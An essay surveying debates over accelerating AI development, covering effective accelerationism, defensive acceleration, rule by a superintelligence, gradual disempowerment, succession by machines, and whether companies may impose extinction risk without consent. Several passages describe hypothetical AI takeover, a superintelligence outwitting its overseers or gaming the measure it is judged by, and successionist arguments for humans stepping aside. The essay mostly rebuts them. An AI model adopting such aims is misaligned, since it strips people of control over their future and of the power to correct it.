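Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the computing company Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that e/acc is building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

Verdon set out the reasoning behind this in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by a flow of energy can arrange itself to absorb more of it. Verdon infers that the universe favours whatever captures useful energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. In his view, life does this by copying itself, intelligence does it better, and markets do it better still by moving resources to whoever uses them best. He concludes that people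 should follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up. He also argues for leaving markets free, because no regulator understands an economy well enough to steer it and evolution needs variety to work on.

In a footnote, Verdon traces the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s. Land described capitalism as something like an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human beings and their machines. He did not think it would benefit people, and wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the same process but calls it perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Land and Andreessen agree that the process is powerful but disagree completely about whether it is good for people, so its power can't be what makes it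 good.

The main objection to e/acc is that even if the universe tends towards more intelligence, it doesn't follow that people ought to help. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Darwin's defender Thomas Huxley made the same objection in 1893 to people who wanted to base morality on evolution. He thought ethical progress depended on fighting the process that produced us rather than imitating it. Also, nobody would need to join a movement to bring the outcome about if physics made it inevitable, and if people can prevent it, they need a reason other than physics to let it happen.

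The argument from physics is also weaker than Verdon suggests. A forest fire or a hydrogen bomb turns energy into disorder much faster than a living forest does. Nothing in thermodynamics makes libraries or laboratories special. The argument for variety is better, since regulators do predict badly and competition often produces what no planner would. But evolution depends on some variants surviving while most fail. Humanity has only one planet, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

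Andreessen and Verdon both still seem to hold these views. In August 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) likened fears about AI to the old debates about nuclear power. Verdon argued for speed again in a debate that Andreessen's firm reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026).

### What superintelligence is supposed to bring

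Verdon could welcome superintelligence whether or not it helped anyone, but the other arguments depend on its benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most detailed account of these benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He predicted that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In that time, medicine might defeat nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan. He also hoped for cures for most mental illness and economic growth of as much as 20% a year in poor countries.

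*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects that enthusiasts seldom explain how greater intelligence would solve problems such as poverty and climate change. Its doubts about whether AI can be creative in research look weaker now that an OpenAI system has produced the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson described in October 2026, but its question about poverty still stands. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet the disease killed about 1.25 million people in 2023, mostly because they were poor and lived far from good clinics. A better drug would have helped some of them, but most lacked access to a drug that already existed.

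Even where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, thinking is only part of the work. Nielsen notes that science depends on observation, which can take a long time. Robots could speed up many experiments, but a trial that had to show people living to 150 would still take decades. Amodei made much the same point in his essay, which is why he predicted a century of progress in a decade rather than a month. His forecast may well be right for diseases that researchers can study quickly in cells and animals, but it is much less secure for ageing, and Bostrom's case for haste depends mostly on progress against ageing. More wealth is a poor substitute for longer lives, as Jones's model showed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that if the value of extra money falls quickly enough as people get richer, a society should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes it grow.

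Amodei no longer argues only for speed. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers, though Häggström complained that he still treated pushing ahead as the only option. In September he called on the leading laboratories to slow down. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed, and the White House objected.

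Amodei therefore supports pacing, but he still rejects a full stop. In a second essay on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years and an international agreement, and that research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Both men want the benefits, and they disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe.

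### Speed in some directions only

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should try to slow technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. Everyone else in this dispute so far has treated technology as a single thing that can go faster or slower. The order of inventions matters even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can. A world that learns to make vaccines quickly before anyone can design a plague is safer than one that learns these in the reverse order. The principle is consistent with what is true in Andreessen's record, since it supports most inventions, and it does not depend on Aschenbrenner's assumption that everything speeds up together.

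It is hard to apply because the same discovery often helps both sides. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes, that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". For example, Paul Christiano and others developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems safer. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the money they brought in sped up the race.

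Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a political form. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he replied to Andreessen that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. His alternative, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is to hurry to build technologies that are more useful for defense than for attack and that don't require anyone to trust a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagined a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because cheap air testers detect the virus, buildings filter their air, and any modern clinic can make the vaccine from public instructions. For AI, he wants tools that extend what a person can do rather than agents that act on their own.

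Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defence, found a criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said that he might be right if strong AI were 50 years away, but that nobody can build all these defences in three years. He largely accepted this and proposed making AI's users legally liable for harm, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

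He argued similarly in his 2026 debate with Verdon. Coinlive reports that he thought delaying AGI by four years would be worthwhile but delaying it by 400 years would be unacceptable, though he doubted that humanity could choose even the shorter delay. In early December he attacked a plan for a supposedly safe company to win a decisive lead over everyone else. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he wants stronger defences spread among many parties and wider access to models whose weights anyone can download.

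These last two wishes can conflict. Wide access stops one company from ruling everyone, but nobody can recall a model once the public has its weights, so the brake would have to work on the chips. Defensive acceleration also assumes that a defence exists. Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no preparation could stop. Air filters, secure software and fast vaccines are worth building whatever happens with AI, and they would make many attacks less deadly, including some by machines. But nobody has described a defence that would reliably hold against an opponent better than people at finding its gaps.

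## Handing over: rule by machines and replacement by them

Andreessen says that people will always be the masters of their technology. Others who welcome superintelligence expect people to lose that mastery and think the result could be good. They may have either of two futures in mind. In one, people live comfortably under a superintelligence that makes the important decisions. In the other, called succession, machines replace humanity altogether. Someone can accept rule by machines and still be horrified by succession, so the two need separate arguments.

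### The kind master

Suppose a superintelligence governs well. It ends wars, cures diseases and rarely tells anyone what to do, but nobody can overrule it or switch it off. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, people in this world are very free. Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) reject that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains their view with the example of a slave whose kind master could whip him at any moment but leaves him alone. As the slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, he has less and less trouble. His life is getting better, but it would be strange to say that he is becoming free.

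Republicans call the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power one cannot check, however kind its holder. Philip Pettit, the leading republican philosopher of recent decades, counts people as free only if nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, calls what the slave lacks "antipower", meaning a power over his master to match his master's power over him. In 1769 Joseph Priestley argued similarly that a power that could make Britain's lightly governed American colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

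Handing over a decision doesn't always lead to domination. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but only because she told him to, and she can have the key back tomorrow. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights is in Andrea's position, whereas people who could never take back control from a superintelligence would be in the slave's position.

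In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that better institutions can't prevent this, because the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination. Democracies already give power to central bankers who know more about money than voters do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and change the bank's mandate. These checks depend on overseers who can judge how well the bank is doing. If a superintelligence reasoned in ways that no human could follow, the checks would fail together, and a legal right to switch it off would be of little use if it could outwit anyone who tried.

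Some definitions of domination may exclude machines. On the usual republican view, as another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only agents can dominate people, meaning beings that act on beliefs and desires, so a hurricane cannot. But people would be just as powerless under a machine that had no real desires, so a definition that excludes it is too narrow. People may also control the machine, and they are agents.

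### Lewis on power over nature

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, doubted that humanity as a whole gains power from technology. His examples in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943, are the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. An airline passenger can fly only if someone is willing to sell him a ticket, and other people can use aeroplanes to bomb him. Lewis concludes that what we call man's power over nature is a power "exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

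Some of those other people haven't been born yet. If one generation learned to shape its descendants however it liked, all later generations would be weaker, even if they inherited wonderful machines. Within that powerful generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make the choices for billions of people.

Lewis then asks what would guide the Conditioners. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they also had to obey, which Lewis calls the *Tao*, a Chinese word for "the way". The Conditioners would be choosing which conscience to give people, so Lewis thinks they could not consistently let their own conscience make the choice. They would have only their impulses left, and impulses come from nature, so humanity's conquest of nature would end with nature ruling humanity through the Conditioners.

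This last step is too quick. Someone choosing which values to teach can rely on the values she already has, as parents do, and learning that evolution produced our conscience doesn't make us lose it. But the earlier steps fit AI well. A handful of companies decide what their models should value, and some write constitutions for them. If such a model came to govern, the people who shaped it would in effect rule others born long after they died. Lewis was grateful that the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children had always frustrated plans to remake human beings, but a superintelligence with fixed values could outlast any such resistance.

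Lewis assumes that the Conditioners get what they want, but AI developers can't yet reliably give a model the aims they intend. His warning will therefore matter more if alignment research succeeds. A machine that pursues its makers' aims is safer than one that doesn't, but it also gives its makers more power over everyone else.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People might also lose control without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. In outline:

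1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become better or cheaper than people in almost all these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. The less these systems need people, the less reason they will have to serve them.
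4. Trouble in one system will spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence governments.
5. So humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future.

The best evidence for the third step comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less need to listen to anyone else. A government funded by AI profits could behave the same way. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

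In the milder outcome, people would be richer than ever, but nearly all economic activity would serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare their position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing but who have little influence over the countries they live in. In the worse outcome, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. Taxing AI and giving everyone an income would help with poverty, but citizens would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

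Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the pressures that push people aside but not those that counteract them. People strike, organise and vote for bans. They also act on what they expect to happen, as savers do when they withdraw their money from a bank they think will fail. A society that expected to lose its influence might therefore have its crisis early, while people still had some power. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it.

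The oil pattern has exceptions too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do well in most rich democracies, although the economy no longer needs their work. But they have children with jobs, and a politician who took away their pensions would alarm everyone who hopes to retire. If nobody worked, citizens would have to rely on their legal rights alone. Norway's history suggests that such rights can survive if they are strong before the money arrives, which is a reason to strengthen them now.

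### Is good rule enough?

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should aim for a version of one of these outcomes, though many people would call any of them a disaster. On several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by how good its decisions are. AI systems could become wiser, kinder and far quicker than any human government. Voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and handing them to better decision-makers might be a further improvement.

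As safeguards, the proposal says the machines should keep thinking about ethics and change their minds when they find good arguments, which partly meets Lewis's worry about one generation's values lasting forever. It also says people should not hand over control until they have strong evidence that the machines are not scheming and have seen them hold consistent preferences and do well at smaller jobs, such as running a company. People might also keep control of the resources near Earth and leave distant parts of space to the machines.

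Bentham's Bulldog is right that self-rule isn't the only thing that matters. Republicans can agree by treating freedom as one good among several. Parents have great unchecked power over small children, yet few people would abolish families to end it. If a superintelligence were certain to end famine and war, many people who had lived through either would accept it as a master, and people under a dictator would have no self-rule to lose.

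But the comparison with elected representatives ignores that voters can remove them at the next election. Knowing best also doesn't entitle anyone to give orders. A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but she can't lock him up until he does. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

Someone who cares only about results can ignore Estlund, but still needs to know whether the results are good. Rost points out that people would have to judge a superintelligence by some measure, such as health or reported happiness, and that a clever enough ruler could raise the score without improving anyone's life. Perhaps only the superintelligence could tell whether the measure was still a good one. People can judge this during a trial period by comparing the machine's decisions with their own. All of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions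 apply before the handover, but people would most need to check on the machine afterwards.

Even someone who places no value on self-rule has a reason to keep the power to take decisions back, because people will need it badly if the machine isn't good and will seldom use it otherwise. Keeping this power is risky, since people might overrule a good machine by mistake, perhaps in the middle of a pandemic. It would also be hard to keep, because Rost expects legislators to extend the machine's mandate each time it succeeds and emergencies to lead to further extensions, so a limited handover could gradually become a complete one.

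### The case for succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went much further in *Mind Children* (1988). For most of life's history, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Culture now carries a growing share, and Moravec expected machines to carry on our culture without our genes. He thought of these machines as our children, and in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he hoped that some of them would support us for a while in our retirement.

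Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, was gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that a war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them would kill billions, but he still leaned towards building them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons for not worrying about AI, cites his view that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. It adds that most AI researchers don't realise some of their colleagues really think this.

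Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession by AI, or by people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. His argument has four steps: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power.

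Even if all four steps are true, they don't show that succession would be good. Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but he expects designers to understand the minds they make and so be able to improve them. The summary of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* (2026) recommends greeting the move to designed minds with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

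Patel replied that he would want to know what kind of change was coming, just as a Russian tired of the tsar had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. Sutton's contrast between copying and design also doesn't describe today's AI, since developers don't yet understand the models they train.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, agrees that not every successor would be acceptable. He wants AI's builders to aim for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in their place. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, an article in Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea in New York. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In Futurism's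 *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier agrees that few people believe in succession, but says those who do tend to hold very influential positions.

### Is it speciesism to prefer humans?

One of those influential people may be Larry Page, who co-founded Google. In an argument with Elon Musk, who feared that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the usual form of the word, "speciesism", in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The charge against people who oppose succession runs:

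1. It is wrong to count a being's interests for less merely because of its species, or because of what it is made of.
2. Future machines could have interests at least as important as ours.
3. So it is wrong to prefer a human future to a machine future merely because it is human.

The first premise is hard to reject. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter as much as similar suffering in a person. But giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't entitle more intelligent beings to take over others' home. Singer used the principle to protect chickens from a cleverer species, so it would be odd to use it to justify letting cleverer machines displace people.

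The philosopher Bernard Williams thought some loyalty to our own kind was not a prejudice. In "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that anyone who then tried to judge the case impartially would have misunderstood their situation, and that we should ask them which side they were on. This loyalty can justify defending ourselves, but not cruelty to machines that feel.

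The charge of speciesism is therefore stronger against people who would build conscious machines and keep them under permanent control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. The republican argument supports him, because a human master who treats them kindly still dominates them. Anyone who built a conscious superintelligence might have to choose between dominating it and letting it dominate them. The best way to avoid that choice is not to build one, at least until people know how humans and a superintelligence could share power.

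### Would human extinction waste the future?

The impersonal view, which values total welfare regardless of which species enjoys it, usually favours caution because extinction would mean losing billions of years of good lives. An asteroid that killed us might well leave those years empty, but a superintelligence that killed us would still exist and might build a civilisation full of happy minds. Someone who holds the impersonal view can therefore argue that extinction by AI need not involve any loss of future welfare.

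This weakens the usual argument, but by less than it seems. On Bostrom's figures from 2003, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. If a machine civilisation were worth 90% as much as a human one, extinction by AI would waste only a tenth of the future's value, and the same reduction in risk would still be worth a delay of a million years. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be too long only if the machines' future were worth more than 99.9999% as much as ours.

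People who use this argument for haste therefore have to show that machines would do about as well as we would, or better. Some say we should treat a human civilisation and a machine one as equal, since nobody knows which would be better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about minds of every kind, and would hate to see people enslave machines that feel. But they expect a superintelligence built in haste to produce almost nothing of value. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. It might also seize resources that alien civilisations, or better machines, could have used.

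Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but nobody enjoys them, not even the AI, which never had feelings. The parable is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence or complexity is valuable in itself. It is less effective against someone who expects machines to learn some human concerns from the human writing they train on. They might, but some of the right concerns may not be enough. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants machines to take over eventually, thinks that getting a few hard ethical questions wrong could remove nearly all of the future's value.

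### Are they our children?

Sutton says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and feel horror. Moravec appeals to the same parental feeling in his title, *Mind Children*. Every generation gives up control of the world to the next, and most people are glad to leave it to their children.

But people would die whether or not they had children, and their children usually make their old age easier. A machine that replaced us early would take away years that people would otherwise have lived. Parents also try to pass on decent values before they give up control. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, so being related to one's successors is not enough. When he suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, but parents teach their children to be honest without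 waiting for universal agreement.

The appeal to family also conflicts with the idea of a *worthy* successor, because parents don't love their children for being the best available. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a cleverer, happier boy. *Why I am not a successionist* takes a similar position at the level of the species, preferring our actual descendants to an AI successor that spread faster and scored higher on some objective measure of welfare. If we owe machines the love we owe our children, their merits are irrelevant, and calling them our children adds nothing to a claim based on merit.

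### A successor that feels nothing

Suppose the successor proves theorems, composes symphonies and settles a thousand planets, but has no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children". If value depends on how someone's life goes, this future is worth nothing, because nobody in it has a life that goes well or badly. G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either, but few people would accept a beautiful, empty world in place of their descendants.

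Most supporters of succession seem to agree that the machines should be conscious. Faggella lists consciousness among the traits of a worthy successor. The title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, The Trajectory's *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, includes the same condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* also favors machines that are distinct individuals and have art and curiosity as well as science. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, but it would have no obvious reason to write music.

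Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Astral Codex Ten notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. That may not rule out machine consciousness, since philosophers disagree about whether consciousness needs a brain or only the right kind of processing. Asking the machine won't settle the question, because a model trained on millions of descriptions of feelings could describe them whether or not it had any. If people stepped aside for a machine that felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake, whereas waiting to find out would still leave a deserving machine nearly all of the future.

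### A happier successor that kills

Now suppose there is no doubt that the successor is conscious, wise, and happier than any human has ever been, and that it makes room for itself by painlessly killing everyone. If only the total amount of happiness matters, this is a good outcome as long as the machines are happy enough. Robert Nozick described a similar creature in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from what it consumes that maximizing total happiness would require us to feed ourselves to it. He meant it as an objection to judging acts only by total happiness.

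No amount of happiness in others could justify machines killing eight billion people, because the machines would have no right to take their lives. On the person-affecting view, there is also no benefit to weigh against the deaths, because nobody whom that view counts would gain from being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares say that killing everyone who gets in the way of a grand vision "sounds like supervillain behavior".

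Supporters of succession can't defend it just by replying that they want a peaceful one. *Why I am not a successionist* presents a thought experiment in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. They kill nobody, but the chimpanzees lose their future to a decision that others made for them. This is quite unlike the gradual evolution of some apes into human beings.

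Replacement by machines would be least objectionable if everyone freely decided to have no more children and left the world to them. This would wrong no one alive. Pope Leo XIV would still object, since he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". In Catholic teaching, every person has a dignity that doesn't depend on ability, so a more able machine would have no better claim to the world. An unbeliever can accept much of this, because if worth rose with ability, cleverer people would already be entitled to replace the rest of us. But this argument doesn't show that people must continue the species when none of them wants to. That conclusion requires Leo's faith or something like Jonas's duty to humanity.

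Very few people want humanity to end, so a succession that everyone chose is unlikely. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. By that standard, no company may build humanity's successor without other people's consent.

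## Consent: who may take this risk for everyone?

Sutton's standard, that change should be voluntary, also applies to people who have no wish to replace humanity. A company that builds superintelligence to cure diseases may still be gambling with the lives of people it has never asked. The argument against it runs:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people unless they agree to it or a fair procedure authorises it.
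2. By building superintelligence, a few companies would impose such a risk on everyone.
3. Most people have not agreed to this, and no fair procedure has authorised it.
4. So the companies would be acting wrongly, however large the expected benefit.

The argument works even if the gamble is a good one. Someone who secretly bets his neighbour's savings at excellent odds wrongs her even if he wins. But the argument does require a serious risk, so people who think loss of control is practically impossible will reject the second premise. A 1% chance of killing everyone is serious, since it amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War.

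### What counts as consent

A person gives actual consent when she understands a proposal, is free to refuse it, and says yes. Hypothetical consent means she would say yes if someone asked her and she thought clearly. Procedural consent means a fair process in which she has a voice, such as a vote in parliament, has approved the proposal, even if she dislikes the result.

In 1908 Mary Schloendorff let doctors at a New York hospital examine her under ether, but said she told them not to operate. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. In 1914 the judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and cannot wait. In such an emergency, doctors can rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what the patient would have agreed to, because they cannot ask. Bostrom compares superintelligence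 to surgery and calculates that most people now alive would gain from an early launch. Even if he is right, hypothetical consent is not enough here, because these people can be asked and nobody has asked them.

Actual consent works well in medicine because each patient decides about her own body. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that it works badly for collective decisions, where it would give everyone a veto. He also rejects the usual alternative of adding up everyone's expected gains and losses, because a large gain for one person can then justify endangering another who gets nothing. He starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, and in a 2003 paper he argued that overriding it is acceptable only if her exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

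Aviation passes this test. Crashes very occasionally kill people on the ground, who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take the risk. But their risk is tiny, most of them benefit from air travel, and regulators approve every aircraft design and can withdraw that approval. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Vaccination is a more favourable comparison for AI companies, because it can impose a risk of serious harm to achieve a much greater good. Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can spread from one child to another. It usually protects the second child too, but in rare cases it has paralysed people who never took it. Health authorities accepted this risk because polio was paralysing hundreds of thousands of children a year. They tested the vaccine on limited groups first, and several countries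 switched to a killed vaccine once polio became rare.

Superintelligence might also work to everyone's advantage, but it does badly on the rest of Hansson's test. No regulator has approved the risk, the companies' owners would collect much of the profit, and nobody could shut the machine down after a loss of control. Hansson later added that people must accept an arrangement in practice, by using its benefits. Nearly half of American adults use AI tools every week, and a company might cite this as acceptance, but someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter has not agreed to let the company build something that might kill her.

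### Those who cannot wait and those not yet born

If the first premise required actual consent from everyone, nobody could drive a car or build a dam. Accepting a fair procedure in place of unanimous consent meets that objection, but it lets the companies reply that they work legally under an elected government. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. That gives the companies some authority in the United States. But Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk, and leaving an activity legal is different from deciding to accept a danger to everyone's life.

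Dying people can complain that they have not consented to delay. Their complaint is serious, but a patient's right to consent lets her decide what others do to her, not accept risks on other people's behalf. Many countries let terminally ill patients try unproven drugs because the patient bears nearly all the risk. If superintelligence could endanger only volunteers, they should be free to try it too.

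We cannot ask future people for their consent. Parents and governments regularly make decisions for them, usually by guessing what they would want. Wales has had a commissioner to speak for future generations since 2016. If superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no descendants to complain, so a builder's prediction that our descendants will be grateful is little evidence that the risk is worth taking.

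### The unilateralist's curse

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a collective decision. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

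Suppose a machine would do more harm than good, and each of the five laboratories that could build it has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead and builds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table compares this with the chance under rules that require agreement.

| Who must agree | Chance that a harmful machine goes ahead | Chance that a good machine is blocked |
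|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Nobody in the example is reckless or selfish. The paper recommends that people in this position act as the group would, for example by holding a vote. A laboratory that is more confident than its rivals can also apply the lesson alone, by treating that difference as a sign that it may be wrong. Giving everyone a veto is a bad rule too, as the last row shows, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

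Real laboratories share methods, staff and commercial pressures, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, a vote among them would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single laboratory. A better vote would include people who do not stand to profit.

### The Statement and the Declaration

The best-known demand for such a decision is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

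The second condition makes this more than a safety proposal, because a machine that every scientist considered safe would still need the public's support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says in a comment in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well but leaves out the second. The statement does not specify which public's support is needed or how strong it must be.

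The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice also signed, which shows that opposition crosses political lines. So did researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's own page gives 71,390 signatures, but the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, perhaps because the totals date from different times. Even the higher figure is less than 0.002% of humanity, and the signatures cannot show what most people want.

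*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, covers much more, including children, jobs and companies' legal liability. *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, reproduces part of the declaration. That excerpt repeats the statement's two conditions, adds that powerful systems must have an off switch, and says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. A coalition this broad is hard to dismiss as one party's project, though its members may have different reasons for signing.

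### What the polls found

When the statement came out, Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable. "We did", he added. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had asked 2,000 American adults, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. The institute published a second American survey in *New Poll* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, published another in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

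Pollsters with less of a stake have mostly asked about the pace of AI in general. Their polls include *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), YouGov's polling for The Economist (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC.

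| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (30% never); 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
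| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
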